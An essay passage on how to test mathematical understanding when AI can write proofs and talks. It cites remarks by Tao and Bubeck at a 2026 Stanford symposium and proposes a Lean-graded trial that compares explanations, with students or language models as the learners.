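At a Stanford symposium in spring 2026, Tao said the right test of a proof is "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions", according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026). This test resembles Turing's oral examination, and the questions matter because AI can now write the talk. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that people can produce correct work without the process that normally leads to understanding, and that the result may look the same as if they had gone through it. Tao and other mathematicians also want stronger oral defences in mathematical training, according to Bumiller's *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’*.

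Part of such a test could be machine-checkable. Researchers could randomly assign students to one of two explanations of the same theorem, take the explanations away, and ask them to prove new, related results in Lean without help. A program would mark the proofs, and the better explanation would be the one whose students proved more. This would measure whether an explanation lets people do something new, which is close to what Krenn and his colleagues ask for. The test would miss benefits that appear years later, and if teachers knew what kind of problem to expect, they could drill their students in it.

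The trial would also be slow, because few people can study a research-level proof. Researchers could replace the students with language models, as in the guessing game where one model had to explain a concept to another, and compare thousands of explanations in a day. But an explanation that helps a model may not help a person. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who also spoke at Stanford, thought people might soon outsource thinking but said "you have to do the understanding for yourself". If the aim is for people to understand a theorem, the trial still needs some human students.
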